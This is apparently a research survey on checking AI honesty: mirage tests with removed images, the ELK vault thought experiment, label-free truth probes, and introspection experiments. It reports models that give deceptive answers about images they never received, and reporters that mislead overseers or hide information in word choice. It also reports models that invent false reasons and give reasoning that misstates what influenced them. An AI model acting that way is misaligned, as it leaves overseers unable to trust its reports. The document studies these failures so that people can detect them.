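They tested ten downloadable models, some of them trained several times from different random starting points. A judge model compared each response with a caption of the image the model had received, so a response that correctly described a wrong image did not count as a mirage. On blank and wrong images, the mirage rate fell from 45.0-88.2% to 2.9-18.1%. No mirages remained for blank images. Most of the remaining mirages involved wrong images of the right kind, such as another patient's X-ray. A test that only removed the image would not have revealed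 them. These cases are also hard to judge. Two people disagreed on 46 of 140 of them, compared with 13 of 140 blank images.

Real failures can be less clear-cut than a blank or unrelated picture. *Beyond the Evidence Boundary* (2026) therefore degrades medical images step by step with noise or blur. Its findings depend partly on how the results are encoded. With a different encoding, the number of skin-lesion cases classified as "direct" mirages under noise falls from 204 to 127.

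OpenAI had already used a similar kind of training. Its August 2025 system card (a safety report) for GPT-5 describes removing important parts of users' requests, such as images, and rewarding the model for admitting that it couldn't complete the task. OpenAI then tested its models on CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts, with all the images removed. It classified 87% of responses from its earlier model o3 as deceptive, and 9% of those from gpt-5-thinking. The two models differ in other ways too, so this training may not account for the whole improvement.

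The 9% is much lower than the average of more than 60% that Asadi and colleagues later found for a group of models including GPT-5. Their questions, prompts and judging rules were different, and some of their tests used GPT-5 with its reasoning switched off. A model's mirage rate means little without these details. Anthropic's models also show signs of progress. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the company's own tests, Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.8% on handling missing context, up from 80.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, though missing context can include much besides images.

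A model trained to decline questions may also decline ones it should answer. Ahmed and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B four times with the same method but different random starting points. The model refused between 3.5% and 25.0% of questions that came with the correct image, depending on the run.

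## A reporter trained on human answers: the vault thought experiment

An auditor who removes an image knows the model can't have seen it, but for some other questions, no one can tell whether a model's answer is right. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, ask what happens if developers train a model on human answers to easy questions, then rely on it for questions that people can't answer. The title refers to the general problem of getting a model to report something its internal state represents but its ordinary output doesn't show.

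### The vault

In the thought experiment, an AI system protects a diamond in a vault. Part of the system, the predictor, receives camera footage and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show if the system takes those actions. The system searches for a sequence whose predicted footage people would approve of. Many sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people can judge them only by the footage. They would approve of a sequence that protects the diamond, but also of one that swaps it for a convincing fake.

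The developers therefore add a reporter, which has access to the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train it on human answers. To make sure these answers are correct, they use only simple cases, in which a weaker AI operates the vault and anyone watching can tell what happened. Some of these cases include attempts to tamper with the camera, but only obvious ones.

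### Two reporters with the same score

The argument has five steps:

1. The predictor's internal state contains information about where the diamond is, including in cases where the footage is misleading.
2. People label only cases in which they can tell what happened, and they make no mistakes.
3. One possible reporter, the direct translator, finds the diamond's location in the predictor's state and expresses it in human terms. If the state records what is at each point in space, for example, the translator can search those points for the diamond.
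4. Another possible reporter, the human simulator, takes only the actions and the footage from the predictor. It then works out what a person would conclude from them.
5. In every labelled case, the person's conclusion is correct. Both reporters therefore give the answer on the label, and their training loss is the same.

They give different answers only when tampering would fool a person.

| What happens | What the footage shows | Human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
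|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | An empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| A thief hangs a picture in front of the camera, then takes the diamond | Someone hanging a picture | No | No | No |
| A thief tampers with the camera undetectably, then takes the diamond | The diamond | None | No | Yes |

The simulator doesn't need any wish to please people. It reaches the wrong answer because it reasons from the footage, as a person would.

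The argument proves that the labels people can supply do not determine which reporter the developers get, so something else must, as with the stars and moons. This doesn't mean they will get the simulator. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible at first sight that translation is the most natural way for the reporter to answer, and say only that it isn't obvious which reporter training would find.

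Mistakes in the labels would favour the simulator. If the people watching missed the tampering in 10 of 1,000 training cases, a perfect translator would match 990 labels and a perfect simulator would match all 1,000.

The first step can also fail. If a fake diamond looks perfect, a predictor could get the footage right with a rule that diamonds stay where they are, much as a model can get most leg counts right by always answering "four". Its state would then contain nothing about the diamond's actual location for a translator to find. Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of what a model knows, but one sign they list is a feature of the predictor's computation that reliably correlates with the diamond's location and makes its predictions more accurate.

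### Getting better labels

Christiano and colleagues test each proposed remedy by looking for a conceivable case in which it would fail. One such case is enough to reject the remedy, however unlikely the case is. In early 2022, their research group held a contest inviting others to submit proposals. It drew 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, according to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*.

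An obvious remedy is to label cases that would fool an observer. A trusted person could operate the vault, secretly tamper with the camera and then record what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of, and the operator exploits one of them. An observer who thinks of only three others will see nothing wrong, so a reporter that simulates this observer will contradict the operator's label.

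The counterexample is a reporter that simulates a more thorough person, who checks all 100 weaknesses. This reporter matches the operator's labels but misses an attack based on physics that no one understands. Developers could use AI assistants to improve human understanding, but the predictor might learn such physics from data with much less computation than explaining it to people would take. A reporter might simulate the process that produced the labels, however good they are.

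Some contestants proposed training on judgments of increasing quality, hoping the reporter would generalise to perfect ones. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes applying a similar idea to language models by telling the model during training how good the oversight is, then asking it in use for answers that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. The Alignment Research Center's objection to the earlier proposals was that the reporter might learn to simulate an evaluator who is better than any in training but can still be fooled. If the labels state the quality of the judgment, the reporter may also behave badly when asked for a quality that never occurred in training.

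### Penalties and rewards

If two reporters match the labels equally well, developers can try to make training select the translator by adding a penalty to the loss. Training then selects the reporter with the lower penalty.

A penalty on complexity favours the translator only if the dictionary it needs is smaller than the model of human reasoning that the simulator has to contain. This may stop being true for larger predictors, because only the dictionary's size depends on the predictor. Suppose human reasoning takes a million parameters to describe. If a small predictor needs a dictionary of 100,000 parameters, the penalty would favour the translator. A larger predictor with less familiar concepts might need a dictionary of 10 million, and then the penalty would favour the simulator.

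Penalising computation time has a similar weakness, although here the translator can reuse work the predictor has already done. Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about this approach and don't rule out that some set of training questions would make it work.

Another proposal is to penalise reporters that use the last stages of the predictor's calculation. The predictor should work out that a thief takes the diamond before it works out what the camera shows afterwards, so the translator could stop earlier than a reporter that predicts what people will believe. The counterexample is a thief who first rigs the camera and will take the diamond only if no one can notice. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but it is not yet certain whether the thief will take it. A reporter that predicts people's beliefs can therefore answer "yes, the diamond is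 safe" before the translator can answer.

Consistency checks compare a reporter's answers across cases. Suppose two break-ins are nearly identical, but tampering is visible in only one. A simulator would report a theft only in that one, and the mismatch might look suspicious. But a reporter could also calculate which answers would pass the checks. That might take more computation than translating, and Christiano and colleagues call their argument against consistency checks "very far from watertight".

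One prizewinner proposed a related check. In an imagined series of thefts, a screen goes up in front of the camera faster each time, until on the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames. The simulator's answer changes abruptly at the tenth attempt, while the translator's stays the same. Developers could penalise a reporter whose answer changes abruptly when the predictor's state has changed only slightly. However, the predictor might store facts as something like sentences, where inserting "not" is a small change with a large effect on the meaning, so a correct translation would change abruptly too.

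The simulator gives the same answer whenever the footage is the same, so other proposals reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's state even then. But a reporter could earn that reward without tracking the diamond, by treating the state as a random number and using it to choose among the events that a person would consider possible.

Developers could instead reward answers that help a second AI reconstruct the predictor's state. The reporter could then hide information in its choice of words. Restricting it to short, consistent answers would make this harder, but it might still encode information in answers about things the footage can't confirm or refute, such as events on the dark side of the moon. The Alignment Research Center considered this a substantial extra assumption and gave prizes to proposals that only this counterexample could defeat.

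Many of the counterexamples assume that simulating a person is simpler or faster than translating. No one has measured this for the kind of system in the thought experiment, so the counterexamples show that the remedies could fail, but not that they would in practice. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution is possible at perhaps 50%.

### A wrong translation that fits the labels

A reporter that reads the predictor's state can still misinterpret it. Suppose one variable in the state records whether the diamond is on the pedestal, and another records whether something heavy is on it. If the two variables have the same value in every labelled case, a reporter that uses the second to answer whether the diamond is there will match all the labels. But if a thief swaps the diamond for a glass copy of the same weight, this reporter will answer "yes", even though the first variable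 records that the diamond is gone.

This reporter differs from a human simulator because it never predicts what a person would believe. Its interpretation of the state makes all the labels true, but is wrong. The same objection applies to decoders trained on labelled examples to describe a model's activations in words.

More labels help rule out coincidental matches. If a state has 10 million unrelated yes-or-no variables, each equally likely to be "yes" or "no", about ten of them will match 20 labels by chance, but practically none will match 1,000. The weight variable would still match all 1,000, because its correlation with the diamond isn't a coincidence.

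Knowing how the predictor uses each variable would help. One prizewinning proposal was to alter the predictor's state just enough to change the reporter's answer, rerun the rest of the predictor's calculation, and ask people whether the reporter's other answers now make sense. Those answers should make sense if the altered variable represents the diamond. The counterexample is a reporter that detects the alteration, treats it as a coded description of an imaginary situation, and answers as a person would about that situation.

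### Looking for truth without labels

If human labels can't single out the translator, researchers can try training a probe without them. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) do this in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* with contrast-consistent search (CCS), which uses the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

For each question, they write one version with the answer "yes" and one with "no", and collect a language model's activations for both. They subtract the average activation of each group, so that the probe can't rely on the difference between the two words. The probe then assigns each version a probability of being true, p⁺ for "yes" and p⁻ for "no". Training minimises the average of

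(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1. The second term penalises the probe for giving 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

Across ten datasets, CCS was more accurate than asking the model directly, but EleutherAI, a research group, warns that CCS results vary widely between runs, datasets and models. The loss also doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true", because a probe that gets every answer backwards has the same loss.

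Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, raise a more serious objection. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether a character in the prompt thinks the answer is "yes", a probe has zero loss if it sets p⁺ to 1 and p⁻ to 0 when the property holds and does the reverse when it doesn't. Consistency therefore can't distinguish truth from any other property the probe can detect. What a person would believe is one such property, so CCS could find a human simulator.

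This shows that such probes exist but doesn't show that training finds them. But Farquhar and colleagues also found cases in which CCS labeled statements according to a character's opinion. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two versions, which is the words "yes" and "no". The assumption behind CCS is then that the next most prominent difference is knowledge. They propose sorting the activations into clusters and subtracting the averages within each cluster, to remove other prominent features too.

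### Anthropic's internal coherence maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, have a model generate its own training labels. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), searches for the set of labels D with the highest score:

U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)

P(D) measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others, by summing the logarithms of the probabilities it gives those labels. I(D) counts contradictions, such as marking two solutions to the same maths problem correct when their answers differ. α sets the balance between P(D) and I(D).

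The search usually starts with eight random labels. At each step, the model labels another example, and the program resolves any contradictions. The program keeps the new labels if the score rises. If the score falls, it sometimes keeps them, but less often as the search goes on. It can also revisit earlier labels, which limits the effect of a bad start.

On tests of maths solutions and common misconceptions, training on these labels worked as well as training on the reference labels. In another test, the model had to decide which of two blog posts a man had written. ICM reached 80% accuracy, while five human annotators averaged 60% on a sample of 100 pairs.

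Wen and colleagues also trained a reward model on nearly 400,000 examples without human labels. It scored 75.0% on RewardBench, compared with 72.2% for one trained on human labels. They then used each reward model to train an assistant. The assistant trained without human labels won 60% of direct comparisons, as judged by another Anthropic reward model. Both assistants were far behind the released Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had much more training.

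The result for blog posts is evidence that ICM does more than reproduce what annotators would guess, but it doesn't rule out that the model is simulating better-informed people. For common misconceptions, a model could label the answers correctly by predicting what an expert would write. The vault requires correct answers in cases where every available expert would be wrong, and none of these tests includes such cases.

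ICM's labels also still depend on words people chose. For the reward model, the prompt asked which response was "more helpful, harmless, and honest", so the labels reflect what the model had learned about those words. In a test designed to make ICM fail, the researchers preferred poems that mentioned the sun but asked the model only which poem was better, and its accuracy was no better than chance.

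ICM's errors may also be systematic. In prompts, its labels worked better than equally accurate labels with randomly placed errors. Wen and colleagues suspect this is because ICM's labels fit the model's own understanding of the task. If so, checking the labels against that understanding would not reveal the errors.

### Stress tests in 2026

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested several label-free methods on harder datasets. They tested a substitute for ICM that needs less compute, in which the model repeatedly relabels examples using its previous labels. Earlier work had found this method about as accurate as ICM, which they did not test. They also tested the original plan for the vault, which was to train on easy questions and hope that the result generalises. They trained a probe on labelled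 statements about which of two numbers is larger, then applied it to other tasks.

In one test, the methods had to identify which of two solutions to a maths problem was correct. When the researchers added a character who agreed with a randomly chosen solution, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Most lost less than five points with extra punctuation and less than two with a change of tense. The loss was largest when the distracting feature was someone's opinion, which is also what a human simulator reports.

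Another test used political statements with separate labels for accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was accurate, nearly all the methods gave answers that matched the political leaning labels better than the accuracy labels. The exceptions were probes that combined many directions in the activations.

Another test used sequences of computer commands, some of them malicious. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, no method that learned from them had an AUC above 0.75. The probe trained on number comparisons reached 0.87 with the larger of two Llama models, but only 0.67 with the smaller. Training on easy questions can therefore generalise surprisingly well, but a developer without reference labels couldn't have known which model it would work for.

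The methods also failed to show when a question had no factual answer. Given a mixture of maths solutions and statements of political values, they scored both with similar confidence.

Canavan and colleagues tried combining probes, and adding easy labelled examples to label-free training. Both sometimes helped, but neither worked reliably. They tested only Llama 3.1 models that answered without written reasoning, and they left out methods that retrain the model itself, so stronger systems may do better. They could measure all these failures only because they had reference labels. They warn that a failure could go unnoticed in the cases where developers most want such methods.

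## Reports by language models about their own internal states

People ask language models questions such as how they reached an answer or how sure they are. The answers are hard to check because a model can learn what to say about itself without having access to the state it describes. Its training text contains many descriptions of thoughts and feelings, and developers later train it on examples of how an assistant should talk about itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) gives the example of a model that correctly calls itself a transformer-based language model. The model learned this in training and could say it without examining anything inside itself.

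Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, therefore requires that a model's report be accurate, that it depend causally on the state it describes, and that the model not have inferred that state from its own earlier words. The report must also come from some internal recognition of the state. For example, a model that researchers push towards the word "love" might answer "I am thinking about love" only because "love" has become the most likely next word. Lindsey tests the causal requirement directly but has only indirect evidence of internal recognition.

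### Concept injection

To test whether a report depends on an internal state, an auditor has to change that state in a known way. Lindsey's method, concept injection, works as follows:

1. Ask the model to "Tell me about bread" and record its activations at one layer just before it replies.
2. Subtract the average activations for 100 other words. The result is a vector (a list of numbers) that represents bread.
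3. Tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its network and will do so in half of the trials.
4. Ask whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. From just before this question until the end of the answer, add the vector to the activations at the same layer.
5. For comparison, ask the same question without adding anything.

If h stands for the original activations, v for the vector and α for the strength of the injection, the altered activations are

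h′ = h + α · v

Another model grades the answers. To pass, the tested model must answer coherently, claim to detect a thought and name the right concept. It fails if it mentions the concept before claiming to detect anything, because it could then have inferred the injection from its own words.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection layer and strength. None of the released Claude models claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection, so the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, only two of 50 answers suggested that it had recognised the injection.

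In another experiment, Lindsey asked the model which word came to mind when it read a sentence, but filled in its answer with a random word, such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that word, the model usually said it was an accident. If Lindsey had added a vector for "bread" to the model's activations while it processed the sentence, Opus 4.1 was more likely to claim that it had meant to say "bread", and it invented a reason. Adding the vector after the word did not have a similar effect. The claim of intention therefore depended on earlier activations, although the claim and the reason were both false.

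### Detecting a change without identifying it

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the main experiment with 821 concepts and two large models that anyone can download. The table gives each model's rates at its best layer, counting only coherent answers and answers that denied any ability to introspect.

| Model | Detected an injection | Named the concept | False alarms |
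|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |

The models detected injections much more often than they correctly named the injected concepts. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it chose "apple" 74.8% of the time. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is. Injecting a concept's vector also makes a model more likely to talk about that concept, which could explain the correct names. Consistent with this, the models named the concept correctly far less often when the researchers stopped the injection before the answer began.

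The absence of false alarms on control trials doesn't rule out the possibility that adding a vector makes the model say "yes" to all sorts of questions, because those trials contain no vector. Lindsey tested this with 20 questions whose answer is "no", such as whether people can breathe underwater, and found no increase in "yes" answers. Lederman and Mahowald used questions closer to the original one about injected thoughts. At many layers, Qwen reported an injection in another model as often as in itself. Even at a layer where it rarely reported one in another model, strong injections led it to claim in 29% of cases that it felt as though it had hands. It claimed to detect an injected thought more often than that, so a general tendency to say "yes" doesn't explain all of its detection claims, but the raw detection rate probably overstates its ability to detect injections.

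In small models, nothing may remain. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) measures the bias from the scores, called logits, that a model gives to possible next words before it converts them into probabilities:

shift = [logit(Yes) − logit(No)] with injection − [logit(Yes) − logit(No)] without injection

Suppose an injection raises the model's score for "Yes" minus its score for "No" from −6 to −2 when the question is about injected thoughts. If the same injection also raises this difference by 4 when the question is whether the Moon is made of green cheese, the model has shown no sign of detecting the injection. In the small models tested, the general shift towards "Yes" explained the whole increase.

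Macar and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, give evidence against this explanation for a larger model, Gemma 3 27B. They injected the difference between the vectors for two concepts that the model usually detected, and then injected the opposite of that difference. If detection depended only on a push towards "yes", the model could detect at most one of the two, because opposite vectors would push in opposite directions. It detected both for 23.3% of 1,000 such concept pairs.

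The results also depend on the prompt. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that giving Llama-70B a document about introspection lowered its accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, while such information raised Qwen-32B's accuracy.

### How preference labels affect the answers

Macar and colleagues traced the ability to detect injected thoughts to preference training, which uses pairs of responses with one labelled as better. Before any assistant training, Gemma reported detecting a thought in 42.3% of trials without an injection and in about 40% of trials with one, so its answers did not indicate whether a thought had been injected. Another model, OLMo-3.1-32B, has public versions from each stage of training, and it began to distinguish the two kinds of trial only after preference training.

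The researchers then repeated this stage on a small scale, starting from the version trained only on example responses. They measured the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate.

| Preference labels | Detection minus false alarms |
|---|---|
| Original | +14.4 points |
| Shuffled | +0.6 points |
| Reversed | −21.8 points |

This comparison used the same kind of response pairs throughout, so the labels made the difference. The effect remained when the researchers left out any one subject area.

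Training can also hide an ability. Macar and colleagues suspected that models that learn to refuse requests also learn to deny having thoughts. When they removed the direction in Gemma's activations associated with refusal, detection of injections rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. A "no" from the original model was therefore weak evidence that its activations held no usable information about the injection.

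### Failures and rival explanations

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, found that eight downloadable models could not report whether their activations had been altered. Over 11,216 pairs of trials, one with an altered activation and one without, their reports had an AUC of about 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance. For two of the models, a probe trained on the activations detected the alteration with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy. Qwen2.5-7B always gave the same yes-or-no answer, so an auditor who recorded only its answers would have missed that its stated confidence was lower after an alteration. That confidence separated the two kinds of trial with an AUC of 0.647.

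As a check on the method, Ferrara also tested a model trained to report alterations. It classified all 100 altered and all 100 unaltered trials correctly, including alterations in directions it had not seen in training. This shows that the test can detect accurate reports, but the model had learned to give them from labelled alterations, much as a probe does. Ferrara's conclusion that current open-weight models can't introspect on such changes is too broad, because the largest model tested had 15 billion parameters, while the open-weight models that did better in the other studies had at least 27 billion.

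A more basic objection is that a model could correctly report an injection by detecting only that its state is unusual. In Lindsey's trials, "my activations were altered" and "my state is unusual" are true in exactly the same cases. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) separates the two claims by adding trials in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept but nobody changed its activations. Four downloadable models often classified these trials as injections, even when they were told to distinguish the two. Their reports therefore seem to track unusual states in general rather than injections in particular.

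Singh and colleagues re-examined an experiment in which models predicted labels computed from their own activations. A simple classifier that received only the input words did at least as well as the models. When the researchers changed the labels so that the meaning of the text no longer predicted them, the models' accuracy fell almost to what they would get by always choosing the most common label. This suggests that the models could predict the original labels from the text's meaning, without using the internal states from which the labels were computed.

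*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) replies that detecting an anomaly can itself be introspection if the report depends on the internal change and doesn't just translate it into an answer. Singh and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires the model to represent its own state as a state. They point out that a program could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceeded some size. Its reports would be reliable, but few people would call this introspection. More accurate reports would not settle the dispute, because a model could produce them with or without representing its own state as a state. For an auditor, a positive answer is some evidence of an unusual state but poor evidence of what caused it.

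### What the test leaves open about experience

Opus 4.1 sometimes added that an injected thought felt intense, or described an emotional response. Lindsey can check whether a concept was injected and which one, but has nothing to compare these additions with. To test whether a report tracks an experience, an auditor would have to change the experience and know that it had changed, which nobody knows how to do for a language model.

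Lindsey writes that the results do not directly address whether models have subjective experience, and advises against strong conclusions. How relevant the results are to that question depends on the theory of consciousness. Under some theories, a system can be conscious only if it represents its own mental states, so evidence of such representations would be relevant. Someone who ties consciousness to biology could accept all of the results and still deny that the model experiences anything.

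### Symbols with an influence that models do not report

Models can also be wrong about what influenced an ordinary answer. In *A Heart Means Recursion*, Tartaglini, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed three models a simple coloured symbol before a programming problem. The problem was to list the items in a branching data structure. Recursion (a function that calls itself) and iteration (a loop) are equally valid ways to do this. The prompt told the models to look at the picture and choose a strategy.

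The researchers combined 24 shapes with 12 colours to make 288 symbols and collected 20 solutions for each. They measured a symbol's effect as

ΔP = P(recursion with the symbol) − P(recursion without a picture)

Without a picture, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 never chose recursion, and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose it 40% of the time. With a red heart, Claude and GPT-5.4 chose it every time. A yellow tick raised Gemini's rate to 90%. Random noise and ordinary photographs had little or no effect on this problem. The effects of descriptions such as "an image of a yellow heart" correlated poorly with those of the pictures (−0.05 to 0.31).

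Tartaglini and colleagues then asked the models whether each symbol suggested recursion or iteration. The correlation between these interpretations and the symbols' actual effects was 0.22 for Claude, 0.29 for Gemini and 0.31 for GPT-5.4, so the interpretations account for only about 5% to 10% of the variation in those effects. Claude always interpreted one branching arrow as recursive, but the arrow had no effect on its code. It always interpreted one triangle as iterative, but the triangle made it choose recursion every time.

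The mismatch resembles the gap between how a model defines toxicity and how it labels posts. But the question was what a symbol suggests, not how it would affect the model. A model could correctly judge that most people would associate a plain triangle with iteration and still respond to the triangle differently.

The text that models produce before answering is more direct evidence, because it sometimes includes reasons for the choice. The researchers sorted this text by whether it described the symbol as a factor in the decision. Claude returned no text before its answers. In the table, a symbol is influential if it changed the rate of recursion by at least 10 percentage points.

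| Reasoning text | Gemini, influential | Gemini, other | GPT-5.4, influential | GPT-5.4, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the symbol a role | 25.0% | 19.3% | 50.4% | 74.7% |
| Dismisses it | 71.5% | 77.9% | 16.9% | 15.7% |
| Doesn't mention it | 3.5% | 2.8% | 32.7% | 9.6% |

If the reasoning tracked the symbol's influence, it would attribute a role to influential symbols much more often than to the others. For Gemini the difference is under six points, and GPT-5.4's reasoning attributes a role to influential symbols less often than to the others.

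The figures for Gemini are less reliable than they look. With a starting rate of 40% and only 20 solutions per symbol, as many as half of the symbols with no effect could cross the 10-point threshold by chance. The program that sorted the reasoning also counted a bare description of the symbol as a dismissal. Neither problem explains the result for GPT-5.4, which had a starting rate of zero and often reported an influence that did not exist.

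The effects also depend on the prompt. When the researchers removed the instruction to choose or select a strategy, the symbols had almost no effect on Claude and GPT-5.4. When the prompt did not mention the picture, some symbols still had large effects, but they were mostly different symbols, and GPT-5.4's reasoning never mentioned the picture. Moving the picture to the end of the prompt made more intuitive symbols, such as spirals and branching arrows, the most influential for Claude and GPT-5.4. The mismatch with the models' interpretations may therefore be smaller when the picture comes last.

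In a further test, each model had to choose symbols that would make a copy of itself use recursion. Claude tended to send spirals, infinity signs and arrows, although hearts and triangles worked better. A model that could predict its own responses would have started with a heart. Claude received the copy's response after each attempt and needed 5.2 attempts on average.

### Decoders that answer questions about activations

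If a model's own reports are unreliable, an auditor can train another model to describe its activations. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, did this with a decoder, a copy of the model under examination that learns to answer questions about the original's activations:

1. OpenAI's o1-preview writes an instruction, such as to speak like a pirate, followed by a user's message and a reply that obeys the instruction.
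2. It also writes questions and answers about the conversation, such as "How will the assistant speak?" and "Like a pirate".
3. The original model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, processes the text, and the researchers record its activations at layer 15.
4. They insert these activations at the start of the decoder's network, add the question, and train the decoder to give o1-preview's answer.

The 16,732 training examples cover goals, personas and information contained in the prompt. The answers are labels, so the decoder depends on which questions o1-preview generated and how it described each conversation. Pan and colleagues also had o1-preview, instead of Llama, write the replies in these conversations because it followed the instructions better. If Llama ignored an instruction to speak like a pirate, the label would still be "like a pirate". The decoder could therefore learn to report the instructed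 behavior instead of what Llama was going to do.

The activations for the instruction also contain traces of its words, so the decoder could take a shortcut by reading "pirate" from them and ignoring the rest. Pan and colleagues therefore sometimes withheld those activations and gave the decoder only the ones for the user's message. These still contain some information about the instruction, because the model processes the message in the context of the instruction.

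The decoder was 32.2 percentage points more accurate than linear probes at answering questions about people and things. In one example, it received activations for text about LeBron James and answered that the sport was basketball. But the decoder is itself a language model, so it could have recognised the name in the activations and supplied the sport from its own training, even if the activations did not contain the sport. To test for this, an auditor could alter only the information about the sport in the activations and see whether the answer changes.

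Pan and colleagues tested whether the decoder's answers are connected to the original model's behaviour. They chose an answer for the decoder to give, calculated what change in the activations would make that answer more likely, and adjusted the original model accordingly. Of the methods they tried, only this one reduced the model's preference for stereotyped sentences by a statistically significant amount. The decoder must therefore respond to something that affects behaviour, but it could still misread an unaltered activation, as the reporter in the vault example could.

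### Names for features

Sparse autoencoders divide activations into parts before anyone describes them. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation h from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here b is a constant, the d's are the directions, called features, and the f's measure how active each feature is. Training penalises both inaccurate copies and the use of many features at once. Training uses no labels, so the features start without names. A person or a language model reads the passages in which a feature is most active and then names it.

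Researchers can score a feature's name by giving it to another language model, asking the model to predict how active the feature will be in new passages, and calculating the correlation between the predicted and real activity. In a simpler test, the model uses the name to pick out the passages in which the feature is active. The score on this test depends on what share of the passages activate the feature. Suppose a feature named "legal language" is active in 100 of 10,000 passages, and the model picks 200 passages, including 90 of those 100. On a test with equal numbers of active and inactive passages, the model would be right about 94% of the time. But in the full collection, 110 of the 200 passages it picked do not activate the feature.

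Both scores concern only the texts that activate a feature. A feature could be active in legal texts, as its name suggests, but make the model write more formally on any subject when a researcher increases its activation. To test whether the name also describes the feature's effect on the model's behaviour, the researcher has to change the feature and have someone who doesn't know its name describe how the output changed. Changing random features by the same amount would show how often a name seems to fit by chance.

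Concept vectors come from a different procedure, but they pass a basic version of this test. When Lindsey injected a concept vector more strongly, the model mentioned the named concept more often. At a suitable strength, the model detected the opposite of a concept vector about as easily as the vector itself, but the words it reported, such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", followed no discernible pattern. Lindsey also warns that a vector may have other meanings for the model besides the word it came from.

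Macar and colleagues named some features for what they do. "Gate" features promote the answer "no" to the question about injected thoughts, and "evidence carriers" in earlier layers suppress the gates after an injection. Names like these let researchers predict the result of an intervention. For example, suppressing a gate should make "yes" more likely. Researchers can't make such a prediction from a name based only on the passages that activate a feature, even if the name scores well.
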